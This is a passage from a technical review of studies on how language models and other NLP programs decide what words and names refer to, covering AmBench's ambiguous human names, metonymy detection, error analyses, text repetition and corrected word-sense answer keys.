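Researchers often describe a model's error as one that people would not make. In *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, Maru, Conia and colleagues write of "trivial mistakes that a human would never make". Ballout and colleagues introduce FOOL with a sentence about eating an apple while holding an iPhone, and say its meaning is clear to a human. That example is surely clear, but they tested no people on the 1,019 realistic sentences, so we don't know whether people would score above or below GPT-4o's 95.6%. For the Chinese counterpart, annotators voted on whether each sentence was reasonable, which doesn't measure whether a new reader would choose the intended meaning.

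Meconi and colleagues tested a human expert on the same 400 items they used to classify GPT-4o's errors. The expert got 91.25% right and GPT-4o got 82.5%. Most of the gap comes from serious mistakes, of which GPT-4o made 25 and the expert made 2. A second expert judged the mistakes without knowing who had made them. These results support the claim that GPT-4o missed cues that an expert would use, although it is too strong to say that an expert would never make such mistakes.

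Only a third of GPT-4o's 45 borderline errors, however, were on items the expert also got wrong. If WordNet's fine distinctions had simply made certain items hard, the model and the expert should have failed on more of the same ones. Meconi and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign of uncertainty, with the model and the expert happening to match the gold label on different items.

Newer models, such as GPT-5.5 on Philippov and colleagues' test set, have exceeded the expert's raw score, but the expert would probably also have scored higher with that set's corrected answer key. On WordNet's fine-grained senses, the models still agreed with expert reviewers slightly less than the reviewers agreed with one another.

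People clearly outperformed the models in the experiments with masked words, Chinese homonyms and WordNet senses, but the models were BERT, small open models and GPT-4o. None of these studies compares people with a leading model of 2026 on short texts where one cue decides the meaning. Apart from a survey about unusual names, the claim that current models miss cues a human would use is extrapolated from older models. Testing it would require giving people and current models the same sentences with and without the deciding cue, since a person who answers "golf" for "Tiger lost the US Open" might do so only because they follow golf more than tennis.

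## Unfamiliar names that look like something else

Names like "Tiger" and "Phoenix" appear many times in training data, but a rare surname may appear only a few times or never. A model then has to interpret the surname from its spelling and the words around it. If the spelling resembles the name of a mineral or a company, the model may mistake a person for a thing.

Researchers call it name regularity bias when a model classifies a name based on the name itself and disregards evidence in the surrounding text. The term does not apply when a model relies on spelling because the text offers nothing better.

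### A city called Obama

Lin and colleagues described the bias in 2020. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for it built from real sentences. In one, Obama "is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", so the name must refer to a Japanese city, but the programs in the study labelled it a person.

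They searched Wikipedia for one-word names that can refer to a person, a place or an organisation. They kept a sentence if a widely used program confidently put the name in the wrong category and a second program, given only the few words around the name, confidently chose the right one. A human checker removed the 1.3% that were faulty, leaving 5,275 sentences. As a control, they collected 5,192 sentences in which the same names were easy to categorise, such as ones about Obama the president.

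BERT-large, trained to label names in news stories, had an F1 of 92.9 on ordinary news and 98.5 on the control sentences, but only 75.6 on the difficult ones. Older kinds of program scored between 28 and 38 on the difficult sentences. Training BERT on a collection four times as large made no difference. In about a quarter of the difficult sentences, then, BERT missed nearby cues that were enough to identify the right category and chose a wrong one, as in the earlier Milwaukee example. These results don't show how common the bias is in ordinary text, because the researchers chose sentences that another program had already got wrong.

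Ghaddar and colleagues then changed BERT's training to make it rely less on names. Hiding the name in some training sentences raised its score on the difficult set to 82.9, and adding noise to the vectors that represent names raised it to 86.1. Combining both methods and keeping the lower half of the network fixed during training raised it to 89.7. The score on ordinary news stayed the same. More than half of BERT's errors on the difficult set therefore came from not using cues that it could learn to use.

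### Why "Adomite" looks like a mineral

The main example in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, by Dzung Pham and colleagues, is "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site," followed by a sentence saying that the culprit was probably there for a few days before leaving. Most of the models they asked took Adomite for a substance. No such substance exists, but historical records include people with that surname.

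Pham and colleagues suggest three reasons a model might read "Adomite" as a mineral: many minerals have names ending in "-ite"; a real mineral, adamite, differs from "Adomite" by one letter; and people more often find "traces of" a substance than of a person.

The phrase "traces of" is also misleading, so the error doesn't come only from judging by the name. The word "culprit" weakly suggests that the name is a person's, but the culprit could be someone who left the mineral behind.

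The ending and the resemblance to "adamite" could also lead to different mistakes. A model might take "Adomite" for a mineral it has never come across, or for a misspelling of one it has. Three changes to the sentence would help to separate the causes:

- Replacing "Adomite" with an invented name like "Adomov" would remove both the ending and the close resemblance.
- Replacing it with an invented "-ite" name that isn't close to any real mineral would keep only the ending.
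- Writing "I managed to find Adomite" would remove "traces of".

Pham and colleagues did not make these comparisons. Their larger test can't separate the effect of the ending from that of the resemblance either, because all the mineral-like names in it are one letter away from a mineral's name, and all the examples they list end in "-ite".

How easily a model can use an ending may depend on how it divides the word. Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and a rare name usually becomes several pieces. Chen, Loca and colleagues give examples from invented Italian words in *Pseudowords as probes* (2026). GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian suffix, but splits "silargloipe" into four pieces that don't suggest any meaning.

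In one of their experiments, 60 Italian speakers and five language models chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real word. The models agreed with individual speakers between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much simpler program that compares short strings of letters agreed 66.3% of the time. The speakers often disagreed with one another, so even always choosing the majority answer would have matched them only about 70% of the time. The models evidently missed some of what an unfamiliar word suggests to people. So we can't assume that a name will mislead a model just because it would mislead a reader, though "-ite" is a much more regular clue than most of those in the Italian words.

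### Twelve thousand names

To measure the problem on a large scale, Pham and colleagues built AmBench, a test of over 12,000 real human names. Each name is one added, missing or changed letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Examples are Canad, Versache and Bosite. The researchers removed names that exactly matched a non-human entity in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph.

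GPT-4o wrote two-sentence texts with a gap for the name and checked that each made sense with both a typical human name and the name of a thing. The researchers then chose five texts for each type of name. In one of the mineral texts, the writer "eagerly learned about" the name and adds that "the subject's true nature is not always immediately apparent". Pairing every name with its five texts gave about 60,000 items. For comparison, the researchers put 200 common American first names, such as Mary and James, into all 25 texts.

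Researchers tested 12 language models and two specialised programs. The models received a prompt to list the personal information in a text and label each item. The prompt came from Rescriber, a tool that helps people remove personal information from their messages to chatbots. Recall is the share of human names that a system labelled as a person's name.

GPT-5 recognised 97% of the common names and 87% of the place-like ones, but only 12% of the mineral-like ones. The table gives recall for five other language models and for Flair, a program built to label names.

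| System | Place-like | Organisation-like | Syndrome-like | Bacterium-like | Mineral-like | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98.3% | 64.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 57.5% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 67.6% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 47.3% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 45.5% | 95.7% | 90.5% | 60.9% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 66.8% | 74.4% | 49.4% | 10.2% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 80.2% | 97.4% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 86.6% |
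| Flair | 92.9% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 80.8% | 40.6% | 96.5% |

Mineral-like names were the hardest for most of these systems, and organisation-like names also caused many errors. Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5 mini recognised far more mineral-like names than GPT-5, and Llama 3.1 8B did about as well on them as DeepSeek-R1. But Llama also listed ordinary words as names. On average, about 4% of its detections did not match the name in the text, compared with about 0.2% or less for the larger models.

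GPT-4o's average recall across the five types is 57% if each type counts equally and about 69% if each name counts equally. The second figure is higher because the mineral-like and bacterium-like names, on which GPT-4o did worst, make up only a tenth of the total. Pham and colleagues use the higher figure for overall recall in their main results and the lower one in their discussion.

After the paper was accepted, they also tested Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which had an overall recall of 92–93%, near-perfect recall on the common names, and no false detections. If 92–93% is the weighted recall, the comparable figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is about 81%.

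The improvement is large, but it may not extend to every type of name. Mineral-like names are less than 5% of the total, so a model could miss all of them and still have an overall recall of 95%. Organisation-like names make up 30%, so a model must recognise at least 73% of them to reach 92% overall, a higher share than Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised. Pham and colleagues conclude that the best models may have closed the gap and that the test needs to become harder.

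### Wrong label or no label

A system can fail on a human name by mislabeling it or leaving it out of the list. The next table shows these failures separately for two types of name.

| System | Organisation-like: other label | Organisation-like: left out | Mineral-like: other label | Mineral-like: left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 35% | under 1% | 5% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | under 1% | 16% | 36% |
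| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | under 1% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | under 1% | 6% | 84% |
| Flair | 17% | under 1% | 56% | 3% |

GPT-5 almost never gave a mineral-like name another label, so it must have left out nearly all of the 88% it didn't recognise. Pham and colleagues treat an omission as worse than a wrong label because it means the model did not detect the name at all. The prompt suggests a different explanation for many of the omissions. It has labels for places, organisations and health information but none for minerals or bacteria, and it limits the list to personal information. A model that took "Adomite" for a mineral would be following the instructions by leaving it out.

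On this reading, the models made the same kind of mistake with both types of name, but they had a label for the wrong category only when it was an organisation. Flair's results fit this reading. Flair has a general label for names that aren't people, places or organisations. It gave 55% of the mineral-like names a label other than person, place or organisation, and missed only 3%. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 30% of the mineral-like names as organisations, perhaps because it detected that they were names but had no better label for them.

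The missing labels can't explain every omission, because GPT-5 left out 13% of the place-like names even though the prompt has a label for places. The prompt also says that the information should concern a real person outside a public context, and GPT-5 may have applied this condition more strictly than other models did. Asking each model what kind of thing the name referred to, with "mineral" and "bacterium" among the options, would show how many omissions happened because the model put the name in the wrong category.

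### Did the models ignore the context?

The low recall is weaker evidence of name regularity bias than it seems, because a model shows that bias only when it disregards evidence in the text, and Pham and colleagues designed the texts to fit both a person and a thing. Many of the sentences therefore don't settle which one is meant, and the model has only the spelling to go on. An ideal reader who had never come across "Bosite" might also guess that it was a mineral. A reader who could list every known mineral would rule that out, but would still have to consider a misspelling.

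However, some of the texts fit one reading better than the other. All five texts for place-like names contain "she" or "her", as in "She offers more than I could ever ask for." In a short modern message, these pronouns usually mean a person, although a writer can call a country "she". The organisation texts mention "the manager", who could be the named person or someone at a company, and the texts for the other three types use only "the subject".

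Recall was highest, or close to it, for the place-like names, which came with the clearest cue, the pronoun "she". This suggests that the models used the pronoun but doesn't prove it, because each type of name had its own texts, so a difference in recall could come from the names or the texts. The clearest cases of bias are place-like names that a model labelled as places despite the "she". GPT-4o did this 8% of the time and GPT-5 less than 1%.

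The models' inconsistency is also evidence that they used the texts. GPT-4o recognised at least 40% of the ambiguous names as human in some of their texts but not in others. DeepSeek-R1 did the same with at least 10% of the names in every type except the place-like ones. Pham and colleagues count this as a weakness, since the five texts for a type are similar in structure and theme. But a model that judged only by spelling would give a name the same label every time, so the wording must have affected the answers, though perhaps not in a sensible way.

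A survey of 204 people shows that the texts give readers little indication of what a name refers to. Each person labelled three texts, choosing whether a name in each referred to a person, a place, an organisation or something else. Averaged over the five types with equal weight, they labelled 66% of the ambiguous human names as human, but also 40% of the non-human names used as controls.

These figures don't show whether people do better than models, because the researchers selected the names for the survey and, in an earlier round, had chosen ones that models often got wrong. They also told participants that each text contained exactly one name, so the survey can't test their claim that people would be very unlikely to overlook a name altogether.

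The earlier round, with only 22 people from the researchers' own institutions, gives some idea of how readers decided. Nearly two-thirds said they relied more on the texts than on the names. They identified common human names in the mineral texts as human only 55% of the time, while the language models were nearly always right about such names across the 25 texts. Relying more on context made people less accurate here because the mineral texts suggest that the name belongs to a thing.

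Even a misleading name can be easy for a model to recognise when the text makes clear that it belongs to a person. *Is 'Hope' a Person or an Idea?* (Latifi, 2025) tested three language models on a short passage in which "April Blake met Justice Hope". DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 96 on the people's names, and correctly treated "Justice" and "Hope" as parts of one name. On AmBench, the same model recognised only 15% of the mineral-like names. The comparison is only suggestive, because the passage contains just 13 words that belong to people's names. "Hope" is also a familiar first name, unlike "Bosite".

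Models also don't seem to label names only by recalling memorised pairs of names and labels. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, replaced labels such as "person" with arbitrary letters and explained the letters in the prompt. They conclude that the models' ability to label names comes mainly from following instructions and generating text. Their test doesn't rule out judging by spelling, since a model could learn that "A" means a person and still use a name's ending to decide whether to label it "A".

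AmBench is therefore good evidence that models often fail to identify unfamiliar human names when the text is thin, but much weaker evidence that they disregard useful context. Running current models on Ghaddar and colleagues' sentences, with a label for every possible category, would test this more directly because the words around each name make its category clear.

### Warnings and worked examples

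Pham and colleagues also tried to improve recall by changing the prompt. A general warning helped little, while an example almost identical to the test texts helped much more. Developers can't know in advance which odd names and sentences users will send, so the general warning is closer to what they could write. The near-identical example may have shown the model only how to label the unfamiliar word in that kind of text.

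AmBench also can't show whether a new prompt makes a model label too many things as people. Every name the models had to classify was human, so a program that called every unfamiliar capitalised word a person would have perfect recall. It would have no false detections either, because AmBench counts a detection as false only when the word doesn't match the human name in the text. A fairer test would put real minerals such as adamite into the same sentences and measure how often the new prompt made the model label them as people.

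Earlier research gives another reason for caution about worked examples. *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (2022) used the difficult and control sentences from Ghaddar and colleagues to test models trained with examples attached to their input. The examples greatly improved performance on the control sentences, where the obvious reading of the name is correct. The study concludes that the examples led the models to use regularities in names, not context.

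Prompt changes helped less with another kind of misleading name, usernames that resemble ordinary phrases. Pham and colleagues put 4,408 of these Reddit usernames, such as "panda-with-a-hug", in sentences where they could also describe a noun. The better of two revised prompts raised recall from 37% to 65% for GPT-5 mini, but only from 20% to 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models also improved on well-known usernames, so part of the gain came from better detection in general.

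A redaction program may still remove a person's name if it mistakes the name for a place or company, but not if it misses the name entirely. Pham and colleagues tested this with the prompts for Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises users' conversations without identifying them. In the first version of the study, ambiguous names appeared in 3.9% of the summaries, averaged equally over the five types, and in 18.2% when the user's message asked to keep the name intact. Common names appeared in 7.6% of summaries with or without the request, mostly because some of them, like Austin and Virginia, are also place names.

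## Names that belong to more than one category

A model can also choose the wrong category for a name that appears thousands of times in its training text, because many familiar names refer to several kinds of thing. The model has learned more than one reading of "Mars" or "Barcelona", and the rest of the sentence has to show which one the writer meant.

### Planets, clubs and courts

Some names belong to unrelated things. Mars is a planet and also a chocolate bar, which is named after the family behind the company. Texts about sweets and texts about astronomy share little vocabulary, so almost any other word in the sentence helps show which Mars is meant.

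Other names are also used for something closely connected with what they originally name, which linguists call metonymy. Barcelona, for example, is both a city and the football club based there. Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *ConMeC*, give the example of a bus that "decided to skip our stop", where "bus" means the driver. Country names often stand for governments or teams. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) describes a language model that read about Australia beating the Canadian football team and identified the winner as the country rather than its national team. The topic of a text helps less with such names, because a report on a football match may mention both the club and the city.

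A category scheme can also force one answer where two are reasonable. *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties* (2024), a manual for labelling names in novels, treats "England" as an organisation when it refers to the national Quidditch team in a Harry Potter book, and "Ministry of Truth" as a place when it refers to the building. But a fortress called the Bastion could be the building that houses a garrison or the organisation that commands it. Similarly, one annotator could label a state's supreme court as an organisation while another labels the neighbouring state's as a building. A model that gave both courts the same label would then be marked wrong on one of them.

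### Detecting a shifted name

Ghosh and Jiang tested how well models detect metonymy, the use of a name or noun to stand for a related thing. They compared Llama 3.1 70B with a BERT model trained on labelled examples. On ReLocaR, a set of Wikipedia sentences in which about half of the place names are metonymic, Llama's F1 for the metonymic names was 86.1 and BERT's was 90.2. On an older set from the SemEval competition, where only 19% of the names are metonymic, Llama scored 50.0 and BERT 61.4.

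Llama's score fell mostly because the two sets mix shifted and ordinary names in different proportions. Its scores on ReLocaR imply that it caught about 94% of the shifted names but also misread as metonymy about a quarter of the names that simply meant the place. At the same rates, its F1 on the older set would have been about 62, because false alarms lower F1 more when few names have shifted.

GPT-4o tended to make the opposite error on common nouns such as "stadium" and "dish". In 6,000 Wikipedia sentences, 29% of the target nouns had shifted, and GPT-4o missed 40% of those. Its overall accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 71.4% for always answering "not shifted" and 86.6% for BERT.

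Llama's accuracy on the nouns fell from 78.0% to 74.5% when Ghosh and Jiang added the sentences immediately before and after. Neighbouring sentences helped recent models with WordNet senses, but they may do less for metonymy because they usually concern the topic that both readings share. Asking Llama to name the noun's category first, and then giving it instructions written for that category, raised its accuracy from 68.8% to 78.1%.

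### Stating a fact and using it

*To Know or Not To Know?*, by Anastasiia Sedova and colleagues, tested six models from 2024 or earlier on 49 names that can each refer to a company and to something else. The other reading is an animal (Jaguar), a fruit (Apple), a mythical figure (Nike), a person (Boeing), a place (Cisco, a city in Texas) or an abstract idea (Triumph). The test separates what a model can state about a name from the reading it chooses when it answers a question:

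1. The researchers asked about each reading explicitly, as in "fruit Apple" and "company Apple". They kept only names for which every model gave sensible information about both.
2. They gave the model all the names in a group and asked it to sort them by what they had in common. If it sorted Apple and Kiwi as fruit, they took that as its preferred reading.
3. They asked for a property meant to fit only one reading, such as a founding year or a date of birth. An answer counted as correct if it concerned the right thing, even if the fact was wrong.
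4. They turned each answer into a yes-or-no question and asked the same model to confirm it.

When a name could mean either a company or an animal or fruit, all six models favored the animal or fruit, but they favored the company over a person or place. Their preferences varied for names shared with mythical figures and abstract ideas. The table shows how often they answered using the correct meaning in the third step.

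| Reading the question calls for | Category not named | Category named |
|---|---|---|
| The model's preferred reading | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| The other reading | 74.5% | 85.1% |

Without the category, the models averaged 80.0%, from 70.5% for Mistral 7B to 88.8% for GPT-4o. The gap of 11 points between preferred and other readings amounts to about five names per model. (The published average with the category named is 90.5%, but the scores of the six models average 92.0%.)

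Every model had already given sensible information about both readings, so gaps in knowledge don't fully explain these errors. In each case, the model missed the cue, which was the property in the question, and chose the wrong category. Some of the cues were weaker than intended, though. For example, a question about the speed of a Jaguar could easily be about the car.

Sedova and colleagues attribute the models' preferences to how common each reading is, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure. Amazon's company page had over 38 million views and Nike's 18 million, and no model gave the mythological reading of either name unless the prompt named the category. For Disney, Tesla and Versace, models tended to choose the person, whose page is more popular than the company's. Scientist QA found no such advantage for famous candidates, but its prompts listed both candidates.

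Frequency alone doesn't explain the result for Boeing. The company's page is only about 1.5 times as popular as the founder's, yet no model took "date of birth for Boeing" to be about William Boeing. In the odds formula, a request for a date of birth should easily outweigh a prior of 1.5 to 1. Page views may understate how often the company appears in training text. The models may also have read "date of birth" loosely, since a common error was to give the year the company began.

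In the fourth step, Llama 3 70B confirmed everything it had stated for over 80% of the names. Mistral 7B, the least consistent model, failed to confirm its own statements for over 30% of preferred readings and 60% of the others. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of these failures. For example, GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, and then gave the same date as the correct one, so it had the right person both times.

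Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test with the leading models of 2026.

### Which categories do models confuse?

Four studies have sorted the errors models make when labelling names. Lu and Huo (2025), in *Financial Named Entity Recognition*, tested six chatbot models on financial news and sorted the errors by hand. Volkanovska (2025), in *A Study of Errors in the Output of Large Language Models*, used a script to compare four models' answers with the answer keys for two collections of scientific texts. Zhan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to label names in news stories and divided its remaining errors into eight types. Ewais, Hashish and Ali (2026), in *Just Pass Twice*, reviewed the errors of a program that uses a language model to label each word of a text directly.

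| Study | Models | Texts | Typical confusion | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Huo | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5, in two sizes each | 201 financial news articles | A company with a personal name labelled as a person | Misunderstood context |
| Volkanovska | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | Climate and biodiversity research | A general term labelled as a specific climate model | Names outweigh context |
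| Zhan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 3,453 sentences of news | A word derived from a place name labelled as a place | Earlier learning conflicts with the labelling rules |
| Ewais and colleagues | Qwen3 4B with added components | Five subject areas, plus film and restaurant queries | A politician confused with a political party | Overlapping definitions |

Lu and Huo put 31.3% of the failures under "contextual misunderstanding", their largest group. Their example is a headline beginning "Johnson Brothers rethink plan", in which a model labelled the company as a person. But two brothers could also rethink a plan, so the headline is only weak evidence that the name refers to a company. A reader who gets it right may simply have heard of the firm. Lu and Huo suggest training models on financial text, which would supply that kind of knowledge.

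Many of their other failures depend on what counts as a name. In 47.3% of the failures, a model labelled something that the answer key leaves out or puts in a different category. Models labelled "German car makers" and Google Maps as organisations, for instance, and "British" as a location. The basic prompt listed people, organisations and locations without defining them, and it had no label for products or nationalities. Five worked examples raised the F1 of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 78.7 to 83.7 and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 77.8 to 83.2, perhaps because the examples showed which names the key includes and how it categorises them. The smaller Llama model did slightly worse with them.

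Volkanovska's prompts included category definitions and three to five examples, but the average F1 was only 0.27 to 0.41, depending on the prompt. There are 13 categories for the climate research texts and 6 for the biodiversity texts, and the distinctions are subtle. The models often labelled "GCM", short for general circulation model, as a climate model. In the answer key, it has that label only in some places, usually where the text makes the term more specific, as in "NASA / GIS GCM". Volkanovska links this to an earlier finding that models give more weight to the name than to the context, which resembles name regularity bias. A model would also need to infer from a few examples how specific a term must be to fit a category.

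In the study by Zhan and colleagues, wrong categories made up 38.2% of Llama's errors. For example, Llama labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, but under the test's rules, words derived from names belong in "miscellaneous". Zhan and colleagues suggest that Llama followed what it had learned in its original training, where "Permian" is a region. But Llama had a chance to learn the test's rule, because they had trained it on 14,041 sentences labelled in the same way. BERT-MRC, an older program, labelled "Permian" correctly.

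Wrong categories made up only 29.0% of BERT-MRC's errors, but its errors also included far more names left unlabelled than Llama's did, which lowers the share of every other type. The two models had similar F1 scores (93.9 for Llama and 93.0 for BERT-MRC), so they probably made a similar number of errors overall. BERT-MRC's lower share therefore doesn't mean that Llama was much worse at choosing categories.

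Ewais and colleagues conclude that their program's errors come mainly from ambiguous names and overlapping categories, not from a failure to understand context. This fits one of their examples well, in which the program labelled the emperor Augustus as a politician where the answer key has "person", since both labels are correct. But two other examples contain cues the program should have been able to use. It labelled *London Calling* as a location, although the preceding words, "The Clash's", point to an album. It also took NIST, a method for scoring translations, for a conference, although the rest of the sentence is about how NIST is calculated.

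These explanations are mostly interpretations of individual errors, and they have the same weaknesses as the earlier guesses about "Tiger" and Fox Sports. Changing the program gives better evidence, and Ewais and colleagues did this for both context and definitions.

### Labelling a name before the sentence ends

In "Paris released a new album", the last word shows that Paris is a person. A causal model, which processes text from left to right, computes its vector for "Paris" before it reaches "album". Because "Paris" is the first word of the sentence, that vector depends almost entirely on the model's prior, which favours the city.

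This matters less for chatbots than for token classifiers, programs that label each token based on its vector. They are attractive because they are fast. Ewais and colleagues built one that labelled a test collection about 22 times as fast as a language model of similar size that wrote out its answers.

Their solution is to give the model the text twice and label only the second copy. If the text has n tokens, the token in position i can draw on:

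- i tokens in the first copy, counting itself
- n + i tokens in the second copy

If each word in the Paris sentence is one token, the first "Paris" can draw only on itself, while the second can draw on six tokens, including "album". The model is still causal, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

To measure the effect, Ewais and colleagues trained two versions of their program with Qwen3 4B, one on single texts and the other on doubled texts. Average F1 over seven test sets was 55.7 with one copy and 70.9 with two. The single-copy version labelled "Autoencoders" as a product instead of an algorithm in a sentence that continues "are trained to minimise". It also failed to label *The Color Purple* at the start of a sentence that later calls it a novel.

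Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, tested the same idea on seven open models and four labelling tasks, including one on names in news stories. The first repetition brought the largest gain. More copies usually helped a little, and the benefit levelled off after two to four repetitions.

Kukić and colleagues also compared repetition with a more direct remedy, removing the restriction that stops each word from drawing on later words. Qwen3 4B scored 92.3 on the news stories with repeated text and 91.2 with the restriction removed throughout. Both methods give the model access to the whole sentence, so this access can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that each repetition also gives the model more capacity to process every word. Another possibility is that a model trained to use only earlier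 words adapts poorly when it can also use later ones.

RoBERTa, which has always used the words on both sides, scored 92.6 on the same news stories with less than a tenth of the parameters. Letting causal models use later words therefore removes a handicap, but it doesn't by itself make them better than older models at choosing categories.

Repetition can help chatbots too. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports results for Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models given the entire prompt twice. When the models did not use reasoning, repetition improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. When they did, it made little or no difference, perhaps because a model that reasons in writing often restates the question anyway. The tests were not specifically about names, so they don't show how often repetition would keep a model from putting a name in the wrong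 category.

### Definitions and short queries

Ewais and colleagues also tested how much their program depended on category definitions. The full version receives them both as text in the prompt and as vectors that it compares with the vector for each word. When the program received only the category names, F1 fell 12.6 points, from 70.9 to 58.3, nearly as much as the 15.2-point drop with a single copy of the text. For this program, at least, missing context and missing definitions both caused many errors, so the explanations in the four studies are compatible.

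Definitions matter especially in short queries, where the surrounding words give little indication of what a label covers. MultiCoNER, a test set of short sentences with little context, would be well suited to measuring this, but the leading models of 2026 don't seem to have published scores on it. The closest results come from Ewais and colleagues, whose tests included two collections of spoken-style queries about films and restaurants.

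The larger program, based on Qwen3 8B, reached an F1 of 76.5 on the film queries and 64.4 on the restaurant queries. It scored between 71.3 and 85.3 on longer passages about artificial intelligence, literature, music, politics and science, so short queries were not always harder. The scores are rough, because the paper gives two results for the smaller program on the film queries, 60.7 and 73.4.

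The low score for restaurants may come more from unusual labels than from thin context. In that collection, "nearby" counts as a location and "cheap" as a price, which few people would guess from the labels. When Ewais and colleagues replaced a generic definition of location ("A geographical place") with one that included words like "nearby", F1 for location rose by 32.6 points. A similar change to the definition of price raised its F1 by 34.9 points.

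## When the answer key is disputed

Few people would guess that "nearby" counts as a location, so a model that leaves it unlabelled loses a point for not knowing a labelling convention. Tests of word senses can also count a sensible answer as an error, either because the gold label is wrong or because the sense inventory separates two senses that competent readers don't reliably tell apart.

Philippov and colleagues found a clearly wrong label in a sentence about what had dominated some talks "for the past week". The answer key gave "week" the sense of a period of seven days starting on a Sunday. Nothing in the sentence suggests a Sunday, and three lexicographers all chose the more general sense, any period of seven consecutive days. The leading models also chose the general sense and were marked wrong.

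"Evidence" is a harder case. A report on a court ruling contains the phrase "no evidence the jury was driven by passion". Two of the lexicographers chose the everyday sense, a basis for believing something. The third chose the legal sense, the means of proving a fact at a trial, because the passage is about a court. The choice hardly changes the sentence's meaning, but a model that picked the legal sense would lose a point even though a professional lexicographer chose it too.

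### 363 doubtful labels

Both examples come from a test set that has been corrected twice. Researchers assembled the original in 2017 from older tests. In 2022, Maru and colleagues corrected many of its labels and dropped unsuitable items, leaving 4,917. Philippov and colleagues then looked for remaining mistakes.

Paying three professionals to check every item would have cost too much, so they reviewed only the items with doubtful labels. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered the whole test, and the 363 items where at least six of them disagreed with the label went to review.

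The lexicographers worked separately. Each of them saw the word in its passage and the full list of WordNet senses, but not the existing label or any model's answer. They could also reply that the item had no answer. A sense became the new gold label if at least two of the three chose it, with these results:

- 211 labels changed.
- 96 labels stayed the same.
- 27 items left the test because at least two lexicographers could not answer.
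- 29 items left the test because the three did not reach a majority.

Some of the 56 removed items had no right answer on the list. One sentence expresses a wish that political leaders were "mute", meaning silent by choice, but the only sense listed was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness. Other items came from badly translated text. In a few, two senses fitted equally well. For "fundamental insights", one lexicographer wrote that both "fit perfectly, and the context doesn't clarify which".

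### One set of answers, three answer keys

To measure how much the answer key affects scores, Philippov and colleagues kept each system's answers fixed and scored them against all three versions of the key, so any change in a score must come from the labels. The table shows accuracy on the remaining 4,861 items.

| System | Original key | 2022 key | 2026 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
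| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

GPT-5.5 made about 710 errors by the original answer key, 399 by the second and 214 by the third. Its answers stayed the same, but correcting the key removed about 70% of its apparent errors. Between the second and third keys, 190 of its answers changed from wrong to right and only 5 from right to wrong.

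The key also affects which system comes first. SANDWiCH, a recent program built to identify word senses, beats GPT-5.5 by about a point on the original key but trails it by ten on the newest. Programs of this kind learn from labelled sentences, so they may have learned some of the old key's mistakes.

Philippov and colleagues tested this idea on SemCor, the collection of about 226,000 labelled words that such programs usually train on. They had GPT-5.5 relabel it, and its labels differed from the originals in 21.3% of cases. When they retrained three older programs on the new labels and changed nothing else, the programs scored 2.4 to 3.4 points higher on the original human-labelled test.

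The retrained programs improved by 11.7 to 17.6 points when the right answer was not the first sense in WordNet, which is usually the most common, but lost 0.5 to 3.3 points when it was. Part of these programs' preference for common senses therefore came from human annotators choosing the first sense too often. No lexicographer has checked the new training labels, so the 21.3% is a rate of disagreement, not error.

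### More reasoning, small gains

On the newest answer key, the gaps between GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are too small to rank them reliably. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 297 items that Fable 5's safety filter had blocked. The best open models, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5, scored 93.4%. These runs, from June and July 2026, don't cover later models.

The table compares accuracy at the lowest and highest reasoning effort that each model offers.

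| Model | Lowest effort | Highest effort | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77.0% | 84.3% | +7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | 94.6% | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 95.6% | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.6% | 94.9% | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.2% | 91.8% | −0.4 |

The weakest model gained over seven points. GPT-5.5 gained 0.6 points, or about 29 items, at twice the cost, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

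Reasoning helped some strong models far more in Scientist QA, where they had to recall a fact, than here, where the prompt already lists the definitions. Strong models may also have little left to gain because many of their remaining errors involve distinctions that experts disagree on.

### Where experts disagree

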